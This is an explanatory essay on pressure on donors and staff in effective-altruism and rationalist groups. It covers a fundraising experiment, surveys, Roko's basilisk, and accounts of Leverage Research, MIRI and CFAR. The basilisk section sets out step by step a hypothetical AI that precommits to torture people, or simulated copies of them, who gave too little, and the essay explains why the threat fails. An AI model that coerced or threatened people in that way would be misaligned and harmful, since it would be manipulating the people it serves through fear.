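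In a separate experiment, the researchers offered people money to answer surveys at the door, which helped them estimate how people valued their time. Using both experiments, they estimated that saying no to a fundraiser was as bad for a person as losing $3.80 when the fundraiser came from the local charity, and $1.40 when the fundraiser came from the distant one. They concluded that the fundraising visits left people worse off on average, even after counting the pleasure some took in giving.

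Those estimates are for refusing a stranger most people will never meet again. The figures could easily be much higher for refusing a friend, a host or a possible employer, but nobody seems to have measured this among donors to existential risk work. An effective altruism group could run a similar test by letting some conference attendees choose beforehand not to be asked to pledge. If pledges fell sharply, the group would know some people had been signing because they found it hard to refuse.

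### Surveys of effective altruists

Rethink Priorities regularly surveys people who identify with effective altruism. The median respondent gives well under a tenth of their income, partly because many respondents are students. Most of the movement therefore openly gives less than the ten per cent in the pledge. This is some evidence that not everyone in it feels intense pressure to give, though people can also feel guilty because they give little.

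More respondents have also said that their mental health improved after they joined the movement than that it got worse. This does not show that guilt over donations does little harm, because joining may also have brought people friends or a purpose, and those benefits could outweigh the effect of guilt in their answers. People who were already anxious when they joined might have got better or worse anyway.

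The people most likely to have suffered are the least likely to answer surveys. Suppose 100 people join and guilt makes 30 of them ill. If 20 of those 30 leave, a survey of the remaining 80 will find only 10 who were harmed, or 12.5 per cent instead of 30. To correct for this, researchers would have to follow new members and keep surveying them after they left. They would also have to ask separately about guilt over money, because its effects are easy to confuse with those of fear of extinction, overwork or loneliness.

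## Roko's basilisk and the claim that donors were threatened

On 22 July 2010, Roko, the LessWrong user who wrote about the altruist's burden, explained why he found generosity lonely. The next day he posted the argument now known as Roko's basilisk, that a future AI might punish people who hadn't given enough money to prevent extinction. He was warning against building such an AI, though many accounts describe the argument as a threat meant to extract donations.

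### What large gifts cost the giver

In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), Roko borrowed an idea from economics about why small groups often get their way in politics. A sugar tariff can make a few growers rich while costing everyone else a few dollars, so the growers lobby hard and few people oppose them. Roko thought a generous donor does the reverse, taking money and effort away from friends, partners and children, who resent the loss, and spreading the benefit across billions of strangers who never notice it.

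He expected friends to find such a donor weird and potential partners to stay away. His evidence was mostly personal. His relationships with his family had suffered, and he knew of someone important in the movement whose partner wanted them less involved. He also cited experiments in which thoughts of romance made men spend more on conspicuous luxuries and made women more helpful in public but not in private. He admitted that these studies were weak evidence.

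He wrote that thinking the world is in grave danger and that only a select group understands this "makes you feel like you are in a cult". He didn't accuse the institute's leaders of causing this feeling. The pressure in his post comes from outsiders and discourages giving, but it could also leave a donor more exposed to pressure from inside. If Ruth's old friends have drifted away and everyone she still sees works on AI safety, she has more to lose by refusing the director of her nonprofit.

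Commenters disputed much of this. One said that friends and family mainly want attention and would be just as annoyed by an expensive hobby. Others blamed the choice of cause, because many people find futurist charities useless or odd, while nobody is offended by donations to fight tuberculosis. One recommended giving a tenth of income, which is enough to matter but too little to make the giver noticeably poorer. Roko accepted that people could give about 5 per cent of their disposable income to an ordinary charity and do very well. He thought people like him would also be fine if they could limit existential risk to 5 per cent of their spare mental energy.

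The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a website hostile to LessWrong, says that some of the institute's donors had partners who threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. Roko's post mentions only one such person, whose partner complained about involvement in the movement, not about money.

### How the argument works

The AI in Roko's second post was supposed to be good. Yudkowsky had proposed building a superintelligent AI that would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Roko, an intern at the Singularity Institute according to RationalWiki, wrote that such an AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risk and gave less than 100 per cent of their disposable income to reducing it.

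An AI can't cause anything that happened before it existed. Roko got around this with an idea from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Suppose two players separately decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if neither does, each gets $1. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $15. Refusing to cooperate pays more whatever the other player does, so under the most widely held theory, each should refuse. Two players who follow that theory get $1 each.

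If the players are identical copies of one computer program, they will make the same choice, so either both get $10 or both get $1. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory under which the program should cooperate, even though its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. The same reasoning might apply to two programs that know each other's code, even if one runs long after the other.

Roko put donors in the position of the earlier program:

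1. About 150,000 people die every day, and a good superintelligent AI could save many of them, so it would want people to have built it as early as possible.
2. Donations would help with this, and people would give more if they expected to be punished for refusing.
3. The AI can't send a threat back in time, but donors who understand how it will reason can work out the threat for themselves.
4. The threat is believable only if the AI would really carry it out, so the AI might commit itself to doing so.
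5. It would then punish people who had understood all this and still kept some of their money.

People who had never thought about the AI would be safe, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. Just reading about the idea might therefore put a person in danger, and in early 2011 a LessWrong user named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that can kill with a glance. Many donors would die before anyone built the AI, so it might torture a simulated copy of them instead. This would frighten only people who think that what happens to the copy happens to them.

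Roko called the punishment unjust because people who ignored the danger might enjoy a wonderful future, while perhaps the less generous half of those working to prevent extinction lived in hell. He warned that giving more out of fear could make things worse, since the AI would have more reason to threaten people who responded to threats.

Roko's way out relied on an interpretation of quantum physics in which everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the universe. Someone who bought a lottery ticket and firmly resolved to donate any winnings would win in one of those branches, and this might satisfy the AI. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". Lotteries pay out less than they take in, so on average the cause would receive less this way than if he donated the price of the ticket.

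### Why the threat fails

Suppose Ruth could have given $1,000 and didn't. By the time the AI exists, she has spent the money on something else. Hurting her won't bring it back, so the AI would use up resources and cause suffering without gaining anything.

The punishment could therefore be worthwhile only if it had changed Ruth's decision beforehand. From the AI's point of view, the value of being an AI that really punishes people, compared with one that doesn't, is

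Δq × D − (1 − q) × C

Here D is the value of Ruth's donation, C is the cost of punishing her, and q is the chance that she gives if the AI would punish her. Δq is q minus the chance that she gives if the AI would not punish her. But Ruth can't inspect an AI that nobody has built. She can only guess what it will do, and her guess will be the same whether or not it would punish her. Δq is therefore zero, and only the cost is left.

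Two programs that could read each other's code might be able to make such threats believable. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. He also pointed out that an AI would do best if people believed in the punishment and it never had to carry it out. A human donor could not tell whether an AI would carry out the punishment or was only bluffing.

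People can also decide to ignore such threats. If Ruth has decided this and the AI can predict her behaviour accurately, it will predict that threatening her is useless. If the AI can't predict her behaviour accurately, the argument fails at the third or fourth step, because neither side knows enough about the other.

There are also many other possible AIs, including some that might punish people for donating or for giving in to blackmail, and nobody has good grounds for thinking Roko's version more likely. In 2020 Roko compared his argument to Pascal's wager and said it had the same weakness. Yudkowsky objected that an AI that tortured people for giving too little wouldn't be pursuing human values at all, and said that if he expected a design to behave like this, he would build a different one.

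These objections fall short of a mathematical proof, because nobody has fully worked out the decision theories involved or shown formally that an agent following them would never give in to blackmail. But Ruth doesn't need a proof to reject the argument, since it requires her to know things about a future AI that no human knows.

Roko nevertheless put the chance of harm at roughly 1 in 500. RationalWiki lists about a dozen assumptions that the argument needs, including that the AI can reconstruct a close copy of a dead person and has no better use for its resources. If ten of these assumptions were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be 1 in 1,024, and several are far less likely than 50 per cent.

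### Whether anyone used it to raise money

Roko predicted that a future AI might punish people for not donating, and he concluded that nobody should build such an AI. People who think he was seeking donations mistake that prediction for a recommendation to donate.

Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, made this point in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), quoting the comments on Roko's post. A commenter named Gerard said that threats of torture would make people storm the institute with pitchforks rather than send it more money. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to choose different goals for its AI, so that it could never punish people who worked to reduce existential risk. He was objecting to one design for a safe AI, not to the whole project.

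In 2015 RationalWiki described the basilisk as an argument that people used to persuade others to accept certain ideas about AI, "or even donate money to them". Bensinger complained that nobody had given an example of this, and that other publications had copied the claim. As a MIRI employee, he had an interest in clearing its name, but a single example would have proved him wrong.

By 2021 RationalWiki had changed its wording to say that the argument itself suggests people should support such work financially. This is a weaker claim than saying that somebody had used the argument to raise money, and the article named no fundraiser who had done so. It also acknowledged that Roko was partly trying to point out a flaw in Yudkowsky's plan.

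The nearest thing to an endorsement of the basilisk in RationalWiki's article comes from Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of the institute. In 2013, after he had left, he said people were foolish not to take it seriously, but he wasn't asking for money.

It is unclear whether anyone has used the argument to raise money since 2015. A published appeal would probably have attracted attention, but one made in private conversation could easily have gone unreported.

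Threatening donors with the basilisk would be a strange way to raise money in any case. The supposed punishment is for people who understand the danger, so everyone else has a reason not to learn about it. The institute's fundraising drives of late 2010 and 2011 appeared on LessWrong while Yudkowsky was deleting discussion of the basilisk there. He would hardly have done that if he had wanted donors to fear it.

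### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky soon posted an angry reply, partly in capital letters, telling Roko, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He wrote that he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail. According to RationalWiki, he deleted the post and all the discussion within four hours. He then forbade the topic on LessWrong, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

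Yudkowsky later said on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right, but was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had promptly published it. He feared that some other version of the idea might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up, since reading about the idea could do nobody any good. He admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, and he called removing the post a huge mistake.

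This explanation is believable, but it makes the original reply sound calmer than it was. In 2010 Yudkowsky told readers that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do extremely evil things. Readers could reasonably conclude that he took the danger seriously, even if he rejected Roko's version of it.

The researcher Carl Shulman, who thought Roko had garbled his work, defended Yudkowsky's motives but not his decision to delete the post. In a comment preserved in *Do you understand the math behind the Roko post deletion?*, Shulman wrote that Yudkowsky had wanted to protect people and had knowingly accepted bad publicity for the institute. Shulman thought the deletion had caused more people to read and worry about the idea than would have otherwise.

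The ban also removed the best answers to the argument, because most LessWrong users who discussed it had rejected it, and the deleted threads were full of their objections. Frightened readers began writing to RationalWiki's editors for help because they couldn't discuss the subject on LessWrong. The editors eventually wrote a separate article with a section for worried readers, and for years that article was the main public source on the affair. When the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk in 2014, Yudkowsky complained about RationalWiki's account. A commenter on *Todays xkcd* replied that he could hardly object to people learning about it there after censoring it on his own site.

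One protester, the user waitingforgodel, did make a threat. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, waitingforgodel promised to respond to further deletions by emailing or telephoning people in support of a law that would supposedly make a safe AI less likely. The user estimated that each response would raise existential risk by 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million. With 7 billion people alive, that would mean 7,000 expected deaths for each deletion, if the estimate were right. Yudkowsky did not give in, which was consistent with his own advice about blackmail.

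The story then spread beyond LessWrong. In 2014, Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* described how Musk found it while researching a pun on "Rococo". An academic article, *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, treated it as a kind of implicit religion. In *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book still calls the basilisk a belief that came from Yudkowsky's website. It did appear there, but Yudkowsky deleted it, and most users who discussed it didn't believe it.

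### Frightened supporters

Roko's post contains one report of real fear. He wrote that someone at the Singularity Institute had worried about this kind of punishment "to the point of having terrible nightmares" and wanted to remain anonymous. Yudkowsky quoted the sentence to answer it. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* runs the quotation and the answer together, so the report seems to come from Yudkowsky. Other retellings changed the nightmares to a nervous breakdown, and then to several breakdowns.

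Yudkowsky made a similar claim of his own when he announced the deletion, saying that the post had done "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. He gave no number. A 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong asked whether they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk:

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 142 | 8.8% |
| Yes, but only because they worry about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
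| No | 1,275 | 79.4% |

About a fifth had therefore felt some anxiety. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share could be higher or lower. Six years of publicity had probably introduced many of them to the idea. The question also covered everything from brief unease to months of distress, and it didn't mention money.

If the director of Ruth's nonprofit told her that a future AI would torture her for keeping her $100, he would clearly be pressuring her. He would also be manipulating her, unless he believed it. There is no good evidence that anyone at the institute did this to a donor.

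The episode is better evidence of how strongly people close to the institute could feel obliged to give. Roko could imagine a benevolent AI that treated giving anything less than all of one's disposable income as a crime, and he took the idea seriously enough to look for a way to escape punishment. He did not need a fundraiser to frighten him, because he had put the threat together himself from ideas that he and his friends discussed every day.

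His fear doesn't seem to have made him a more devoted supporter. He left LessWrong after the deletion and removed his posts and comments. When he returned briefly a few months later, he wrote that he wished he had never come across the link that first led him to think about the singularity.

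## Accounts of pressure and manipulation inside the groups

The best-known accounts of pressure in these communities come from people who worked in them. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi published an essay about Leverage Research, an institute in Oakland, California, whose staff hoped to save the world by learning to improve people's minds. A few days later Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, responded with *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). She thought most of what readers found shocking about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had taken over MIRI's training in reasoning. Neither woman's main complaint was about requests for money.

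### Life at Leverage

Geoff Anders, a philosopher, founded Leverage in 2011. According to *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (Laurenson, 2026), Anders told Tallinn in a New York hotel room that the main obstacle to solving the world's worst problems was a lack of insight into human behaviour. Tallinn gave $100,000, and Thiel later gave hundreds of thousands more. The staff soon ruled out AI research as too dangerous and concentrated on changing themselves. They drew diagrams of their beliefs and goals and tried to "debug" the habits that held them back.

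An anonymous LessWrong user described the arrangements at Leverage in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), shortly before Curzi's essay. Perhaps half the members lived in a Leverage-run building. Paid members had a supervisor who both judged their work and gave them something like therapy. Members signed agreements that stopped them publishing almost anything, and one got a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog on an unrelated subject. Members believed that Leverage had the only plan that could save the world.

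In 2016, Leverage warned candidates that its techniques appeared to cause severe depression, paranoia and nightmares, among other side effects. But people can accept these risks without foreseeing what it will be like to have their therapist, boss and landlord all belong to the same small group.

Leverage Research (2023) estimates that it had 45 people at its largest and used about 140 years of work between 2011 and 2019, at a cost to its nonprofits of $3.8 million. That is only about $27,000 per year of work, though the figure leaves out the group's for-profit companies.

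### Curzi's account

Curzi, who was at Leverage from 2017 to 2019, wrote that a supervisor she trusted had told her Anders might be the best philosopher who had ever lived. Trainers did intimate psychological work on people they lived with or whose funding they decided, and hardly anyone did it on a superior.

Curzi also described an unofficial agreement that people signed when they left, promising not to speak badly of the organisation. She said Anders asked her to sign at least three times, telling her each time that everyone else had. Leverage later said in an email that just over half of the email's recipients had signed, though Anders may never have asked some of the others. If Curzi remembered correctly and Anders knew that people had refused, he was lying to manipulate her.

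In 2018 some researchers came to believe that they could infect one another with harmful mental "objects", which a few called demons. Curzi wrote that she spent many months in "near constant terror at being mentally invaded" and prayed for hours most nights. She later recognised many of her symptoms in a list of the after-effects of leaving a cult. She inferred that the work had caused her symptoms, and that at least one colleague had had a breakdown for the same reason.

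Leverage's plan for saving the world depended, in her words, on "highly moldable young people self-transforming into Elon Musks". Anyone who didn't want a supervisor examining their private beliefs could therefore seem to be getting in the way of saving the world.

### What former colleagues and Leverage said

Some people who had known Leverage supported Curzi. In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), someone who had spent a couple of months there in 2014 wrote that much of her account was true and the rest was consistent with what they had seen. They remembered people working about 80 hours a week, but had not come across a secrecy agreement or talk of demons. They also scored several organisations out of ten for how far they distorted people's sense of reality. Leverage got about 9, and none of the others, which included MIRI and CFAR, got more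 than about 7. These are one person's impressions, and although MIRI and CFAR scored better than Leverage, the visitor did not clear them of the problem.

Several other former staff told Laurenson that they supported Curzi but thought some of what she had written about her colleagues in the essay was inaccurate. One member of Curzi's working group said that many of the specifics were the opposite of what had happened. Laurenson also contacted the person who was most likely the colleague Curzi described as having a breakdown. This person denied having had one, and their boss said they had worked normally throughout. A former Leverage intern wrote in reply to Laurenson's article that several people had clearly had psychotic breaks.

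Leverage Research held its own inquiry in 2021 and concluded that most people's experience had been positive and that three to five of the roughly 45 members had had very negative experiences. The institute accepts that Curzi was one of them but disputes much of the substance of her essay. It also counts its former head of operations, Cathleen, among the three to five, and calls her account the most accurate so far.

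Some people with bad experiences refused to talk to the investigators, so the true number may be higher. Several former members who took part told Laurenson that the inquiry "whitewashed" what happened. Leverage admitted mistakes, including being too tolerant of conflict and having too much faith in psychological solutions, and offered to pay for former staff's therapy.

Laurenson discloses that one of her main sources is a close friend and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported her work. Morris (2026), in *Crying Through the Walls*, puts the grant at $35,000 and calls her history "paid propaganda" because Tallinn funded both Leverage and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This conflict of interest makes the article's reassurances harder to trust than its damaging admissions. However, professional fact-checkers reviewed the article, and it contains a great deal that probably embarrasses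 Leverage.

### Taylor at MIRI and CFAR

Taylor turned down a job at Google in 2015 to work at MIRI for less pay, because she thought making AI safe was more important. Two years later, MIRI's leaders had come to expect human-level AI much sooner, and according to Taylor they became very secretive and told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing a blog post that estimated when advanced AI would arrive, saying that discussing the question would make it arrive sooner. Someone told her that if she disagreed about the date, she must think she reasoned better than Yudkowsky.

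Anna Salamon, who headed CFAR and had made the estimate of eight lives per dollar, did much of the psychological "debugging" around CFAR. Taylor thought there was a clear hierarchy of who could debug whom, and she heard that these conversations sometimes got mixed up with disputes over who should stay at CFAR. When she asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, he said yes.

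In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break after taking psychedelics, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She counted at least three other people in the same social circle, not all of them employees, who had gone into psychiatric hospitals. She suggested it was no surprise that she had come to fear her own thoughts after people had encouraged her for more than a year to believe that a blog post could help destroy the world.

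The content of a delusion often comes from a person's surroundings, so Taylor's explanation of why she feared destroying the world is plausible. Her explanation is much weaker evidence that MIRI made her ill. She mentioned the drugs, and she called her fear that a MIRI executive might have her killed a cognitive error. She also wrote that she did some of her best research at MIRI and wasn't sorry she went there instead of to Google. She felt none of the pressure from overfilled calendars that Curzi described.

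Former colleagues corrected some details, and Taylor added their corrections to her post. She had recalled Salamon objecting that Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, was making a colleague "downvote Eliezer in his head". At the time, Taylor thought Salamon was worried that people would stop agreeing on a leader. Salamon said years later that she had been concerned about bias, because Vassar was lowering people's opinions of some leaders without raising their opinions of anyone. She also said that some people did plan to become like Musk, but that others usually accepted those who didn't want to change. Taylor had also remembered a plan for a small group to take control of the world with the help of AI. Soares said that this was only an example and that the group needn't be MIRI.

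Around the time of these essays, current and former CFAR staff met to name as much as they could of what had happened there, especially anything people had tried to hide. Salamon described the meeting as healing. A former head of CFAR's workshops said he declined the invitation because he couldn't believe he would be welcome or safe. Other former staff also stayed away, so the people with the most serious complaints were probably underrepresented.

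### The dispute over Vassar

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave a different explanation in a comment on Taylor's post, blaming a circle of friends around Vassar. He wrote that they taught people to see ordinary society, including MIRI and CFAR, as hopelessly corrupt, and encouraged them to take large amounts of drugs. In his view, this had made several people psychotic, and the group had then discouraged them from getting treatment.

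He thought most, and maybe all, of the people in Taylor's cluster had been involved with either this circle or a group around the blogger Ziz LaSota. In his account, they were connected to MIRI and CFAR mainly because Vassar's friends had met them there. He admitted he didn't have hard evidence for every point.

A man who suspected he was one of Alexander's cases replied that Vassar had done nothing to cause his breakdown. He suggested that Vassar sought out people already prone to such problems, which would produce the same pattern. Another commenter pointed out that Alexander was crediting Vassar with the power to damage minds through conversation. The commenter compared this to the belief in contagious mental objects among people at Leverage, and Alexander agreed that this was awkward.

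After speaking to Vassar, who disputed his account, Alexander added a correction. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the community, and that Vassar might not have been central to it. Alexander still suspected that some of Vassar's ideas had contributed, and Vassar still denied it.

Even if Alexander's first version had been entirely right, it would have explained the illnesses better than it explained the rules, because MIRI's managers, not Vassar, told its researchers not to ask about one another's work.

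### What the groups asked for

The demands in these accounts fall into four kinds:

| Demand | At Leverage | At MIRI and CFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A proposed share of trainees' future income | None in Taylor's account |
| Labour | About 80 hours a week, according to a visitor in 2014 | Work at lower pay than Google offered |
| Secrecy | Agreements not to publish, and later not to criticise | No questions about colleagues' projects, and no public forecast of when AI would arrive |
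| Loyalty | Belief that no other group could save the world | Deference to leaders about AI, and protection of the organisations' reputations |

The only demand for money in the table was part of a business plan. In 2015 Leverage's members set up a company to train exceptional people, and they hoped its graduates would pay back part of their earnings for years. This would have given the trainers a financial stake in their trainees' careers, but it was very different from telling supporters that humanity would die unless they donated.

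Nevin Freeman, a former member, told Laurenson that he had donated half his salary to people working on AI. After he met Anders, he gave the money to him instead, and then joined Leverage. Freeman doesn't describe any pressure, and he still thinks his colleagues were pursuing something real. But his history shows how giving can lead to a job, and how an organisation can then ask for much more than money.

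By then, refusing can also put a person's home or job at risk. Many people at Leverage lived in buildings that its leaders controlled, and some foreign staff needed their jobs to keep their visas. If Ruth refused her nonprofit $100, she would lose only the good opinion of some friends. But if its director were also her landlord, her therapist and the sponsor of her visa, she would have to think about where she would live before refusing him anything.

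In 2016, the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a summer programme called the Pareto Fellowship, with some staff from Leverage. A former fellow wrote in the comments on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* that some fellows hadn't known Leverage was involved, and that parts of the programme felt like a psychological experiment without informed consent. Leverage considered the programme very successful and hired four of the 18 fellows.

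### Allegations about donors' money

The most serious allegation about donations came from LaSota, who had attended CFAR programmes and then turned against both CFAR and MIRI. LaSota wrote that MIRI had used donors' money to pay off a former employee who was publicly accusing it of misconduct, and called this giving in to blackmail. Taylor mentions a legal dispute, probably the same case, and writes that MIRI pressed people to sign a non-disclosure agreement as part of it.

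This makes a settlement believable, but it doesn't show that MIRI misused donations. Charities sometimes pay to end a dispute because a lawsuit would cost more. Paying to hide something donors had a right to know would be much more serious than paying to end false accusations. There seems to be no public record of how much MIRI paid, if anything. Secrecy makes either explanation hard to check, which gives donors good reason to dislike such agreements.

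In 2019 LaSota and several friends, wearing masks, handed out pamphlets against MIRI and CFAR at a CFAR event. Police sent a SWAT team and arrested them. Taylor first heard that someone close to CFAR had called the police and falsely reported a gun. According to the corrected version of her post, the venue's managers made the call, although a CFAR executive had previously contacted the police about the group. Taylor thought the protesters had taken unnecessary risks, but the arrests made her more afraid to criticise the organisations.

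Laurenson writes that LaSota's group was allegedly connected to six violent deaths as of 2025. Those allegations have probably made people less willing to listen to the group's earlier complaints, but they have no bearing on how MIRI spent its money.

Taylor also makes the broader charge that some effective altruist organisations produce "largely fake research". If true, this would matter far more to donors than one settlement. But she names no organisation, so nobody can check the claim, and she says she knows the details less well than those of MIRI and CFAR.

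Leverage's funding caused a different kind of trouble. In 2017 Anders promised Thiel that within three years he would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at some discipline. The following summer, a staff member called a meeting about the side effects of bodywork, in which one person touched another to explore their mind. Colleagues reported panic attacks, paralysis and rashes, and she recommended slowing down. According to her, Anders then rebuked her for making the others less willing to experiment. Anders said he had thought she and her friends were trying to monopolise the practice.

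Laurenson thinks the unspoken reason was funding, because bodywork impressed donors quickly. If she is right, the staff felt pressure because Anders had made promises to a rich man. Nobody had to ask the staff for money, so people who look only for pressured donors would miss this.

The groups also competed for the same donors. Leverage Research says that it raised $8,000 from one of MIRI's donors in 2013, and that its fundraising caused a lot of anxiety among rationalists. That was less than 2 per cent of MIRI's running costs in 2011, when it was called the Singularity Institute.

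Leverage later capped gifts at $10,000 a year per person and $50,000 per organisation, so that its size would depend on how well the public understood its work. It made an exception for Thiel's foundation, which was giving $135,000 a year.

### Why refusing looked indefensible

Writers on both groups describe the same mechanism. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* raises the concern that people would put up with badly designed organisations if they believed that humanity's future was at stake and that only a few projects could matter. Leaders might then get away with dating their staff, or with using psychological techniques to increase loyalty, because the possible benefit seemed so large.

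Requests for extra work can rely on the same arithmetic as appeals for donations. Suppose the director of the nonprofit where Ruth now works asks her to come in on Sunday and says that a day's work lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, the equivalent of saving about eight lives. Ruth is tired and had promised to see her sister, but she can hardly say that her Sunday is worth more than eight lives, and the same argument would apply the following Sunday.

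The same argument can be used to demand secrecy. If Ruth wants to publish a complaint about the director, he can say that damaging the nonprofit would raise the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and ask whether her grievance is worth eight deaths. Ruth can't check either number, and the director who supplies them also wants her to keep working and stay quiet.

His mistake is to count the stakes on only one side. Suppose Ruth's complaint would certainly cost the nonprofit 0.1 per cent of its effect, but has a 1 per cent chance of making it fix a problem and become 50 per cent more effective. The expected change in its effect is

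0.01 × 50% − 0.1% = +0.4%

She should publish regardless of whether the nonprofit is saving eight lives or eight billion, because higher stakes increase the harms and benefits of publishing by the same factor. If her estimates of those harms and benefits were different, she might have reason to stay silent, but the high stakes would not be that reason. The same reasoning can apply to tiredness, since exhausted people make mistakes and then leave.

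Researchers have a good reason to keep a result secret if it would help someone build a dangerous AI. The institute gave Karnofsky this reason in 2011 for having published so little. It is a much weaker reason to stop Taylor from estimating when advanced AI might arrive, and an even weaker reason not to describe what it was like to work at MIRI.

Taylor thought groups could go on believing that their work was rare and important, because people sometimes have to attempt hard things and those who succeed are unusual. But she objected to groups that claim to be special while hiding the information others need to judge the claim. Such groups are in effect asking for more control and money than they can put to good use.

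### How far to trust the accounts

The people who join these groups may be unusually easy to pressure. A commenter on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* thought the wider community attracted people willing to donate, work for a better world and take strange ideas seriously, traits that would help someone exploit them. Taylor suspected that MIRI wouldn't have hired her if she had been someone who trusted her own judgement over the organisation's.

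This makes pressure more likely to work, but it also makes the effects of pressure harder to measure. A group that attracts anxious and very conscientious people will contain more distress than average even if it treats everyone well. Taylor counted at least four people in psychiatric hospitals, including herself, but nobody knows how many people were in the circle, so her count can't show whether the rate was unusually high. Four out of 50 would be alarming, but four out of 1,000 over several years might not be unusual.

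The published accounts also depend on who chooses to speak. People with ordinary experiences have little reason to write about them at length, and some with bad experiences may stay silent because they have signed agreements, moved on or lost the confidence to object. Taylor said she had kept quiet for years because she was afraid.

She went through Curzi's essay point by point, comparing it with her own experience, and wrote that having another account in front of her helped her remember. Some of the similarity between Leverage and MIRI in her post therefore comes from the way she wrote it. She was also describing events from four years earlier, and she had been psychotic during part of them. Several of the corrections concern what other people had meant, which is easier to misremember than what they did.

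Almost everyone who has written about these events has some personal stake in them. Taylor had worked with Vassar, Alexander had quarrelled with Vassar's friends, and Leverage's critics and defenders had competed for money and staff. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous post, was written partly because Anders had just received a grant and was looking for more. That is a respectable motive, since a donor would want to know what the post described, but Leverage saw it as an attack on its funding.

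The firmest evidence is what people on opposite sides agree on. Leverage itself says that it operated in secret, that some of its staff worked long hours and had little life outside work, and that by 2019 its research seemed to be harming some of them. The best-supported part of Taylor's account of MIRI is the secrecy about research, because MIRI announced in 2018 that it would no longer publish most of its results by default.
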